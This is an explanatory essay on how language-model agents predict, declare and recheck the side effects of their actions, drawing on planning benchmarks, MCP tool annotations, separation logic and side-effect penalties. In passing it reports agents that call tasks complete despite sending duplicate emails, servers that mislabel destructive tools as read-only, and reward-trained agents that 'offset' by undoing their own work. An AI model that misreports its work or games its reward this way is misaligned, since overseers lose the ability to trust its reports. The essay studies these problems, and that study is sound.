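To use two checks well, an agent needs some idea of how likely each fact is to have changed. A classical planner gets this from its effect axioms, but an agent built on a language model usually has none. When it renames a column, it has to predict what that changed, and it will tend to check whatever it is unsure about. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions without letting the model check anything afterwards.

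### Questions with known answers

The usual test borrows a small world from classical planning, where a program can work out the true state after any sequence of actions. The model reads a plain-language description of what each action requires and changes, then the starting state and a list of actions, and answers a question about the result. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, wrote such questions for 13 planning domains, with sequences of up to 19 actions. In one domain, robots carry objects in grippers. If a robot picks up a ball, the questions can concern:

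- a direct effect, such as the robot now carrying the ball
- an indirect effect, such as the gripper no longer being free, which follows from a rule that a gripper is free only when it holds nothing
- a fluent that the action left alone, such as the position of another ball
- a static fact that no action can change, such as whether two places are connected

The questions also differ in how much they cover. *Fluent tracking* concerns the facts about one object, and *state tracking* concerns every fact at once. An *effects* question adds one more action and concerns what is true afterwards, which is close to what the shop's agent needs to know. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models that Handa and colleagues tested. Its scores on true-or-false questions, where guessing would get 50%, were:

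| Question | After 1 action | After 10 actions | After 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | 83.4% | 81.8% | 73.6% |
| State tracking | 70.9% | 57.4% | 59.1% |
| Effects of one more action | 59.8% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Average of all eight kinds | 76.3% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

Handa and colleagues concluded that the models did very poorly on every kind of question, and worse as the action sequences grew longer. The small open models did about as well as guessing. GPT-4o often correctly identified where one object had ended up after 19 actions, but it was barely better than chance at predicting what one more action would do.

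These scores depend on which facts the questions cover. Suppose the shop's agent predicts that renaming the column changes the column's name and nothing else. It is wrong about the signup form, the export and the newsletter script, and right about the other seven of its ten facts. If it held 1,000 facts and the same four changed, it would be right about 997. A test that sampled facts evenly would give this agent a nearly perfect score, even though it missed all the damage.

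### One action at a time

GPT-4o is now an old model, and part of its trouble came from having to work through a long sequence in one go. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, split the work into steps:

1. The model extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call to the model receives the current state, the action and a description of the domain. The model decides whether the action is possible and then writes out the state of every object afterwards.
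3. The model compares the final state with the question.

The second step is what STRIPS did with its add and delete lists, except that a language model does the copying. The table gives my averages of their scores over the seven domains they took from ActionReasoningBench:

| Model | Method | Fluent tracking | State tracking | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Asked directly | 85% | 75% | 79% |
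| DeepSeek-V3 | ProRAC | 95% | 84% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Asked directly | 84% | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | ProRAC | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | Asked directly | 79% | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | ProRAC | 79% | 69% | 67% |

The two larger models gained between 8 and 18 points, and the small one gained almost nothing. On an easier benchmark, with at most five actions and only blocks to stack, all three models reached 100% with ProRAC. Wu and Liu found several wrong labels in the answer key for the version of ActionReasoningBench they used, and suspected the problem was systematic. They corrected the errors they found but couldn't check every question. Wrong labels may also explain some of GPT-4o's low scores in 2024.

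For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, state tracking stayed the weakest of the three, probably because one wrong fact can make the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model copies each fact correctly 99.9% of the time. With 100 facts and 19 actions, it has to make 1,900 copies, and the chance that all of them are right is only about 15%. STRIPS avoided this risk by leaving unchanged facts in its database. In one domain, the starting state lists every connection between the locations, though these connections never change. There, ProRAC lowered GPT-4o's state-tracking score from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu think the long list made it harder for the model to extract and update the relevant facts.

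When they read through the wrong answers, Wu and Liu recognised three old problems from logic-based AI:

- **The frame problem.** The model sometimes changed the state of objects that had nothing to do with the action, and sometimes failed to change the state of objects that did.
- **The ramification problem**, which concerns indirect effects. When a block moves from the top of another block to the table, the lower block becomes clear. The model noted that the moved block was clear and overlooked the one it had been standing on.
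- **The qualification problem.** The model sometimes failed to see that an action's preconditions held, or invented extra ones, and so declared a legal action impossible. GPT-4o mini did the latter especially often.

As with delete lists and dependency records, predicting a change that doesn't happen only leads the agent to make an unnecessary check, while missing a real change causes harm. An invented precondition may stop the agent from acting at all.

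The description given to all of these models listed the effects of every action, so their mistakes were failures to apply rules they had been given. The shop's agent has a further difficulty because it isn't told that the signup form reads the column by name. Wu and Liu acknowledge that the benchmarks are toy worlds, but argue that a model that fails in them is even less likely to succeed in a messier world.

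### Mistakes that give no signal

Cooking is closer to the shop in this respect, because recipes seldom mention what a cook should already know. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write complete robot plans for 100 cooking tasks without seeing the result of any step. They then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, which tracked conditions such as contamination spreading from raw meat to a surface and then to other food.

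In their main example, the robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step succeeds. The plan gets the direct effect right, since the chicken is sliced, but ignores what the slicing did to the board. Lu and colleagues call this a *latent failure*, as opposed to an immediate one, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, where the simulator refuses the action. Some latent failures are irreversible, like this one, because no later step can clean the salad. The table gives the number of plans out of 100 with each kind of failure, for the three proprietary models:

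| Model | Any failure | Latent failure | Irreversible latent failure | Latent failure after a self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 56 | 24 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 32 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 29 | 28 | 16 |

Each of the three open models failed somewhere in 99 or 100 of its plans, and between 46 and 52 of the plans contained a latent failure. Some of these are not overlooked side effects, such as leaving out the baking powder, which doesn't prevent the cake from being put in the oven but does keep it from rising.

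The last column comes from a second pass, in which each model reviewed its own draft against a checklist that included food safety, appliance safety and missing steps. The number of GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures fell from 56 to 14. The model seems to have known most of the relevant facts about kitchens but not to have applied them until it was given the checklist, much as a single sentence about prohibitions redirected the models in Nakayashiki's experiment. The review barely helped Gemini 3 Flash. Lu and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the model reason about the state before each action, which cut latent failures by up to 72%.

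SIMMER doesn't test rechecking, because its plans ran without feedback. Looking wouldn't always have helped, since bacteria don't show up on a camera. A cook who suspects that the cutting board is contaminated should wash it, another case where acting on a suspicion is better than checking it.

An agent can lose track of the state of its environment even when it gets feedback. Song and Cai (*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, 2026) built three simulators in which an agent moves objects between rooms, finds its way through locked doors, or runs tools that need one another's results. After every action, a separate model call updates the agent's written record of the state, adding new observations and removing outdated information. Song and Cai compared this record with the true state at every step. They varied the number of things to track and the number of conditions an action depends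 on.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 moved objects between rooms, it succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. Finer tests put the drop at about 14 things. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the boundary later, but the drop came later for GPT-4o mini than for the larger GPT-4o. They chose the object-moving puzzle for their main experiments because a pilot had shown a sharp drop on it, so such a sudden drop may not be typical. The shop has thousands of facts, but newer models may be able to track far more than these did.

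Their finding about the order of events matters more for rechecking. For each failed run near the boundary, Song and Cai noted when the agent's record first fell below half agreement with the truth, averaged over a few steps, and when the agent first tried something impossible. The record failed first in 71–78% of the runs, typically two steps earlier, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. Agreement with the truth went like this in the puzzle and the locked rooms:

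| Simulator and model | Three steps before the first impossible action | Two before | One before | At that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| Object puzzle, GPT-4o mini | 88% | 73% | 57% | 44% |
| Locked rooms, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% |
| Locked rooms, GPT-4o mini | 86% | 72% | 58% | 46% |

By the time an action failed, more than half of what these agents believed was wrong. An agent that waited for a failure before rechecking would therefore keep most of its errors if it corrected only the fact that had blocked it, such as the location of a missing key. If it had compared its record with the world three steps earlier, it would have had far fewer errors to correct, but the results of its actions would not have prompted it to check.

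### Expecting the wrong reply

An agent could get an earlier cue to recheck by predicting what each action will return and looking further when the result surprises it. This requires a different kind of prediction. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict the next observation, which is what the agent sees after acting, such as a command's output or the next screen of a phone app. The training data came from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, programming tools, web search and desktop computers.

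To test the models, the team collected 2,170 real replies that agents had received while working on established benchmarks. A second model compared each prediction with the real reply and graded the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. A prediction had to match exactly only where the agent's history determined the answer, such as when the agent read back a file it had just written. For unpredictable details, such as a process number, a plausible value was enough.

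| Model | Average score out of 100 | Terminal | Programming tools | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | 58.7 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
| The same model before this training | 54.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 29.3 |

The scores are averages of marks, so 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the predictions were right. Three different models judged the predictions, and all three gave the lowest marks for factual accuracy and the highest for format and consistency. So the models being tested predict the form of a reply better than its content. An agent that looked further whenever a reply differed from its prediction would often be reacting to its own ignorance rather than to an effect of its action.

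The opposite mistake is worse. The database will return a success message for the renaming, as a model would predict, but the form will still be broken. An observation contains only the part of the state that an action returns, and side effects are usually elsewhere. Predicting them requires knowledge of the shop, and the Qwen Team also found that its simulator works less well without a sufficiently detailed description of the starting state.

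For phones, browsers and desktops, the team removed training steps in which the screen didn't change. Most of these came from slow responses, and keeping them would have taught the model to copy the old screen whatever the agent did. Removing them is reasonable for a simulator, but a model trained this way may be less likely to predict that tapping a button did nothing, which is one of the cases where an agent most needs to look again.

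### Which predictions to doubt

Accurate predictions reduce the damage an agent overlooks, but accuracy alone doesn't help it choose what to recheck. Suppose two agents predict how the renaming affects the shop's other nine facts. The first expects only the form and the export to break. It is right about eight facts and wrong about the newsletter script, and it is equally sure of all nine. The second expects nothing to break, so it is right about only six, but it is least sure of the form, the export and the script. With three checks, the second agent corrects all its mistakes. The first can only pick three facts at random, so it has a one in three chance of finding its only mistake. The first agent would still score higher on a benchmark that counts right answers.

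So an agent also has to know which beliefs to doubt and when, and language models are uneven at this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg. The models read up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, mostly about other things, and answered three kinds of question. The first was about the old belief itself, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second took the old belief for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that depends on the new facts, such as a commuting plan for the week.

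Half of the scenarios change the remembered fact itself, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the others, like the broken leg, the change reaches the old memory through something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall:

| Question | The remembered fact itself changed | Something it depends on changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old belief still hold? | 92% | 69% |
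| A request that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% |
| A request that depends on the new facts | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7% overall. A language model did the marking and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. Existing memory systems also did badly. Chao and colleagues found that the best of them, LightMem, retrieved the later evidence for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old belief, but still went along with the request and failed in 99% of those cases.

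Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to try to fix this problem, and Wang and colleagues later compared it with StateGraph. CUPMem decides which old memories to retire when new information arrives, rather than when a question is asked. With GPT-4o mini as its model, it scored 68.0%, against 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On requests that depend on the new facts, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini.

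The facts in STALE's scenarios change because of events in the user's life, not the assistant's actions, so STALE doesn't measure how well an agent follows up its own actions. But it does suggest a weakness that such an agent would share, because the next step in a plan usually takes some belief for granted, just as the request for a maintenance plan does. For example, sending the advertisement that links to the signup form assumes that the form works. Gemini did far better when asked about the belief directly, so the shop's agent might do better to ask, "Does the signup form still work now that I have renamed the column?" before it sends the advertisement. This is the claim-by-claim question from Anand's experiments, where it also did much better than the alternatives.

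*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether agents checked the current state at all. The agents worked on 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, moving patients between hospital beds and assigning traffic to servers. An action returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent had to make a separate call to see the result. It had enough calls to check before every step, but nobody told it how many it had. An impossible action ended the attempt, and the instructions warned the agents about this and advised them to check when unsure.

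Four models, each in three kinds of agent, made 600 attempts. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they acted. On average, they took 5.8 actions and checked the state 0.5 times per attempt. An ideal agent would not have needed to check, because the worlds were deterministic and fully described. But these agents did need to, since impossible actions ended about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. The best agent solved 40% of those tasks, whereas the same model solved 77.5% when it wrote out a whole plan in advance.

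Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that not looking can't explain that gap, because a model that plans in advance doesn't look either. They think a likelier cause is that agents commit to one action at a time, based on beliefs they rarely check. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action first, but it had only the same history and couldn't look at the state. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without it. The researchers chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions because these models don't reason at length before answering, so newer models may look more often.

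This experiment measures whether agents look, but not what they choose to look at, because one call displayed everything. In the shop, no single call displays everything. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to choosing what to check. Before each action that changes state, the agent states what it expects, names something that might be wrong, and tests for it. If the test refutes the action, the agent withholds it and drafts another. The method applies these steps only before an action, but the shop's agent could also use them after the renaming to look for evidence against its belief that the shop still works.

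There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether agents check the right facts after they change something. Nakayashiki's design could be adapted for one. The agent would make a change, such as renaming the column, that breaks a few things it hasn't been told about. It would then choose two or three facts to check, and the experimenters would compare its choices with the facts that had changed. They would also need a version in which the renaming breaks nothing, because otherwise an agent that always opens the signup form would seem to have judged well.

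## Can an agent rely on what a tool declares about its side effects?

A language model has to guess what its action changed, but the people who built the tool often know. If they provided a complete list of what a renaming can alter, the shop's agent could skip checking anything not on the list. Software engineers have written such lists for decades as frame conditions, which limit what an operation may change, but most tools that agents use come with much weaker declarations.

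### Ruling out other changes

A procedure's specification usually has a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterward. For the renaming tool, the postcondition might be that the customers table has a column called "email_address" and none called "email". A tool that renames the column satisfies this, but so does one that deletes the column, with every customer's address in it, and creates an empty one under the new name. So does a tool that renames the column and then empties the orders table.

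In *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter, who devised successor state axioms, attributed the problem to the lack of a way to state that a procedure changes only what it has to. A programmer can write "the orders are the same as before" and "the invoices are the same as before", but these lines multiply just as frame axioms do.

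A *modifies clause* avoids this by listing what the procedure may change. For the renaming tool it might read "modifies the column names of the customers table". The clause is shorthand for a general formula stating that anything not on the list has the same value afterwards as before. It rules out both the emptied orders table and the lost addresses, because it allows a change to the column's name but not to its contents.

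Borgida and colleagues preferred to sort the information by fact. They adapted explanation closure so that a specification lists, for each fact, the procedures that can change it and the circumstances in which they do. This helps an agent that discovers an empty orders table and needs to know what could have emptied it, but an agent that has just acted needs the list sorted by action to find out what it may have changed.

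A modifies clause makes the completeness assumption, as the methods from logic-based AI do, but a program can check this assumption against the procedure's code and reject any step that writes to something outside the clause's list. Nobody could check the real effects of moving a block near a pot of paint this way.

### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the frame condition into the way one reasons about programs. Its statements have the form {P} C {Q}. This means that if P holds before command C runs, then C runs without touching any existing memory that P doesn't describe, and Q holds if it finishes. The logic also has a special kind of "and", written ∗. P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The *frame rule* is:

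If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

A command's *footprint* is the part of memory that it uses when it runs. The frame rule of separation logic lets one prove something about the footprint of a command C alone and then add any fact R about the rest of the memory. The only condition is that C doesn't assign to any program variable that R mentions.

For example, suppose the memory cell at address x holds 3, the cell at address y holds 7, and the command writes 5 into cell x.

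1. The footprint is cell x, so the proof needs only that cell: {x holds 3} write 5 to x {x holds 5}.
2. Choose "y holds 7" as R.
3. The frame rule gives {x holds 3 ∗ y holds 7} write 5 to x {x holds 5 ∗ y holds 7}.

The rule would fail with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗. If x and y were the same address, "x holds 3" and "y holds 3" could both be true, and writing 5 to x would then change what y holds. The ∗ excludes this case by requiring the two facts to describe separate cells.

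R could describe a million other cells without making the proof about cell x any longer. A program that relies on the proof does not need to recheck those cells after the write.

But R can only be about the other cells. The two cells added up to 10 before the write and add up to 12 afterwards, although cell y hasn't changed. The rule doesn't preserve their sum because it depends on cell x. So a fact also has a footprint, the cells it depends on, and it is guaranteed to stay true after a command only if its footprint doesn't overlap the command's.

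### What the database's specification leaves out

Suppose the renaming tool has a proven frame condition that it modifies only the schema of the customers table (the names and types of its columns). The agent can then skip many checks, because the table's rows and their contents are unchanged, and so is every other table. If the shop keeps its invoice numbers in a separate table, the renaming hasn't changed them. If the orders report reads only the orders table, the renaming hasn't affected that either.

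The signup form is broken even though the frame condition is true. Like the sum of the two cells, whether the form works depends on something inside the footprint, the column's name, as well as on things outside it.

The nightly export shows a different gap. It writes a file outside the database, on another machine, but the condition is about tables and columns, so "nothing else" means nothing else in the database. A frame condition covers only what its vocabulary can describe, and its author can't be expected to have anticipated the exported file.

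The tool's author couldn't fix this by writing a longer list, because thousands of businesses may use the same tool, and only the shop knows what reads its email column. The agent therefore needs both the tool's specification, which gives the footprint of the action, and the shop's dependency records, which give the footprint of each belief. It should recheck the beliefs whose footprints overlap the action's.

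### Four hints

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. A *server* offers tools, and a *client*, the application that runs the model, calls them. Each tool has a name, a description and a format for its inputs. It may also have annotations, and the Model Context Protocol schema defines four that concern effects:

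| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | Correct value for the renaming tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | True | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities | True | False |

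The renaming tool counts as idempotent because a second attempt would find no "email" column and fail harmlessly. All four values in the last column are accurate, but an agent couldn't use them to decide which facts to check, because they don't identify the table the tool changes or rule out changes to other tables.

According to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the first three hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask the user for confirmation before a call. The open-world hint also matters after the call, as a warning that the tool's output may contain untrusted content. A group that includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether to annotate tool responses too. Those annotations could be more useful for rechecking, because a response can describe one particular call.

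The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because whoever runs a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. During the original review, one of the protocol's creators asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. When a server omits annotations, as many do, the defaults are the most cautious values, but clients differ in how strictly they apply those defaults.

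Even accurate hints about side effects may not change what a model does. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran all 128 functions from a widely used tool-calling test in the test's own simulators and compared the state before and after each run. They classed a function as a read if it changed nothing and as a write otherwise, and recorded the items each write changed as its footprint. They found 49 writes, 16 of them not idempotent. When they added these results to the functions' documentation as hints, none of the eight models they tested behaved measurably differently.

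The comparison settled most questions but not what counts as destructive. Two human annotators and two language models agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. They disagreed, for instance, about whether overwriting a file is a deletion and whether filing a ticket affects the support staff. A client that trusts a "not destructive" label is relying on the labeler's judgment about such questions.

### Learning what a tool does

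Someone has to write declarations that are more detailed than hints, and keep them up to date in large collections of tools that change often. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models write them as contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level and optionally a cost. The models worked from the tool's description, its documentation and *traces* (records of the state before and after a call).

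Traces supplied details that the documentation left out. According to the documentation, a calendar search returns a list of events. The traces showed that the search also produces the event identifier needed for the next step in the workflow, updating an event. When the best model wrote contracts from documentation alone, a filter using them offered the right next tool at 84.1% of steps. Adding traces raised this to 100%.

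Babu and Iyer then let agents carry out 102 tasks with a collection of 100 tools, while a filter used the contracts to show the agent only the tools it needed next:

| What the agent saw | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| The five tools that best matched by keyword | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| Tools chosen with hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| Tools chosen with learned contracts | 0.980 | 2,528 |

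Learned contracts did almost as well as hand-written ones, and the difference came from one of the four models. But the experiment measured whether agents chose the right tool. The tools were synthetic and returned prepared answers, so no call could damage anything and the agents had nothing to recheck.

The contracts also lack information that an agent would need for rechecking. They resemble a STRIPS action with a precondition and an add list but no delete list, so they don't record which facts a tool makes false, and they have no clause on what stays the same. Only 77% of the best model's contracts matched the hand-written ones exactly. These mismatches did little harm here, because a filter needs only the facts that connect one tool to the next, but a rechecking agent would also need to know about effects that a contract omits.

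Traces alone can't fill the gap. Babu and Iyer point out that a tool may have effects that never appear in the recorded runs. They also decided in advance what vocabulary the models could use to describe a state. If the shop recorded its renamings as snapshots of the database, the traces would show only the customers schema changing, no matter how many exports had failed.

### When the tool doesn't match its documentation

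So far, tools' declarations about their side effects have been true but narrow. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 state-changing tools from four agent benchmarks to test whether the tools behave as documented. For most of the tools, they turned the documentation into a contract of preconditions, effects and frame clauses, each tied to the text it came from. They then called each of these tools in a fresh environment and compared the state before and after.

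They confirmed seven faulty tools, plus a fault in the way one benchmark grades its agents. A later audit of 12 more tools, chosen before anyone had examined them, found a cancelled event that doesn't disappear. Some examples:

| Tool | What the agent reads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Add data to a phone line | The line must be active | The tool adds data to a suspended line and bills for it |
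| Reserve a rental car | The success message repeats the end time | The stored booking has no end time |
| Invite a user to a chat workspace | The user should get an email | The tool never uses the email address |
| Cancel a calendar event | The event will no longer appear in the calendar | Both ways of listing events still show it |
| Write to a medical record | The request was "executed successfully" | No record changes |

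The medical benchmark deliberately simulates writes without saving them. This is explained in its paper, but the agent isn't told in anything it reads. The grader also accepts the success message as evidence, so an agent that believes the message can get full marks, even though it would find its entry missing if it looked up the record.

Bellibatlu and colleagues started from some faults they already knew about, so their audit can't give a general failure rate. They did cover all 25 state-changing tools in one benchmark, AgentDojo, and at least five of these differed from their documentation. An agent that took that rate at face value would assume a 0.2 chance that a call hadn't done what it was supposed to. By the rule p × L > c, it should then check the result whenever the loss from a mistake would be more than five times the resources used by the check. The real chance for any one call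 is lower, since some of the faults appear only with particular inputs. For instance, one tool for editing a scheduled payment can make it recurring but can't make it stop recurring.

Most of the faults are promised effects that didn't happen, and an agent can check for those because it knows what it asked for. But it has to check the right thing. The calendar's data marks the cancelled event as cancelled, so an agent that read back only that entry would conclude that the cancellation had worked. It would have to list the day's events to see the fault.

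The audit reveals less about changes that nobody mentioned. The phone-line tool's documentation, for example, doesn't state what the tool leaves unchanged, so Bellibatlu and colleagues had to invent its two frame clauses. Passing such an audit is also weak evidence that a tool behaves as declared. Their checker missed most of the faults they planted in tools, usually because a clause covered the fault but no test call triggered it.

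### Repeating an action that may have happened

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether the tool did anything. Suppose the shop's agent asks a mail service to tell a customer about a refund, and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, or it may have sent the email but its reply was lost. Sending the request again is right if the first one never arrived, but otherwise the customer gets a duplicate email.

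The obvious solution is to check the sent mail folder before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this kind of problem, using six simulated services with faults at chosen points and a ledger of what really happened. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

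Looking fails if the first request is still on its way. The folder is empty, the agent sends the email again, and a minute later the original goes out too. The strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of these cases. Li proves that no cleverer way of looking would solve this:

1. Imagine one world where the request was lost and another where it is only delayed.
2. Until the delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result in both.
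3. An agent that completes the task in the first world must at some point send again.
4. If the delay is longer than the agent waits, it will send again in the second world as well, because it has seen exactly the same things.

Waiting longer helps if the delay has a known limit. When the delay was 90 seconds, checking two minutes after the original request gave exactly one copy in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait gave exactly one copy in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

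An *idempotency key* lets an agent resend a request until it gets a reply, without checking whether an earlier attempt worked. The agent attaches a unique label to its request, and the service carries out at most one request with that label, answering any repeat with the original result. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, agents used one 98% of the time, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because agents had left the key off their first attempt, and in two cases an agent changed the key when it retried.

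This effect is much larger than that of any description. When Li added a warning to the tools' documentation that a write was not idempotent, the duplicate rate hardly changed (22% without the warning, 24% with it). A warning works only if the model acts on it, whereas the service itself enforces a key. Information about how to check seemed to matter, since removing all mention of how long new entries take to appear raised duplicates from 22% to 34%.

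Agents also relied too much on checks. The strongest models duplicated requests less often when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (28% or more), because without a check they usually asked a person, who could find out. Li also tested a safety layer that told the model it would verify any repeated request. One strong model then stopped asking people for help, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer couldn't detect requests still in transit either.

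In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading its report would seldom have learned of the duplicate. The services are simulated, and the task instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Agents produced more duplicates without that instruction.

None of this is a problem for the renamed column. If the command times out, the agent can send it again, because a second renaming does nothing. The agent still has to find out what the first renaming broke.

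### Replacing a check and directing one

A declaration can replace a check if something makes it true and the agent knows what its belief depends on. The idempotency key meets the first requirement because the service rejects duplicates. A modifies clause meets it if a program has verified the code. A permission also meets it. If the agent's database account can write only to the customers table, its commands can't have altered the orders directly, regardless of the tool's documentation. The post on MCP's blog makes the same distinction between hints and contracts, and recommends network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) for anyone who needs a guarantee.

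Suppose the database does guarantee that renaming changes only the customers schema, and the agent has dependency records for most of the shop. Its nine facts then look like this:

| Fact | What it depends on | What the guarantee does |
|---|---|---|
| Orders report | The orders table | Replaces the check |
| Invoice numbering | The invoices table | Replaces the check |
| Signup form, customer list, nightly export | The customers schema, among other things | Directs a check here |
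| Backups | Every table, perhaps by column name | Directs a check here |
| Newsletter script | The export's file | Nothing, until the agent follows its records from the export |
| Web server, free disk space | Things outside the database | Nothing |

If the agent had only the MCP hints, no row would be marked "replaces the check". A read-only hint from a trusted server could replace every check, since a tool that changes nothing can't have broken anything, but the renaming tool isn't read-only.

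An agent can use a tool's declaration to decide what to check even if it doesn't trust the declaration. If the documentation mentions that the tool also rebuilds the table's indexes, which speed up searches, the agent can check the indexes. A needless check does less harm than a missed change, so an agent can act on a doubtful claim that a tool changes something, but it should demand much better evidence before accepting that something stays the same.

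## How can unwanted change be specified when nobody can list it?

A modifies clause limits what one tool may change, but an agent can usually do a job in several ways, some more harmful than others. The shop's agent could have renamed the column with a single command, which breaks whatever reads the old name. It could also have added a second column called "email_address", kept the two columns in sync, switched the programs over one at a time, and then deleted the old column. The owner would surely prefer the second way, but the instruction to rename the column doesn't include this preference, and nobody could list everything in the shop that should keep working.

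Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the same difficulty for agents that learn from rewards. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the designer can't foresee every disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause great disruption for a tiny gain on its task. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say this seems intuitively related to the frame problem.

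### How far the parallel goes

McCarthy and Hayes couldn't list every fact that an action leaves unchanged, and the robot's designer likewise can't list every fact that the robot ought to leave unchanged. Both would like a short general rule instead.

The parallel fails because omitting something from a reward function has a different effect than omitting it from a description of an action. Under the persistence assumption, if the description of moving a box doesn't mention the vase, the system concludes that the vase is still whole. If a reward function doesn't mention the vase, the robot gains nothing by keeping it whole. The logician can assume that most things stay the same because they usually do, but the designer can't, because an agent that saves a second by breaking a vase will break one every time. The objective therefore has to give the agent a reason to preserve things.

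Such a reason can't be absolute. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty that the agent can outweigh:

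total reward = task reward − β × d(state, baseline)

Here d measures how far the state is from some *baseline* state, and β sets how much that distance matters. Suppose crossing the room earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The path through the vase takes four steps and the path round it takes six, so without a penalty the robot scores 6 by breaking the vase and 4 by going round it. If breaking the vase brings a penalty of 3, the first path scores only 3, so the robot goes round. If breaking eggs brings the same penalty, the robot still gains by making an omelette worth 10.

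### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state the agent started in. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for any distance from this state will also resist changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. In the shop, each new signup would move the customers table further from its starting state, and the agent could lower its penalty by switching off the form.

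The *inaction* baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline creates a different bad incentive. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, so the intact vase differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every later step. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. An agent rewarded for mending the shop's export could likewise collect the reward and break the export again.

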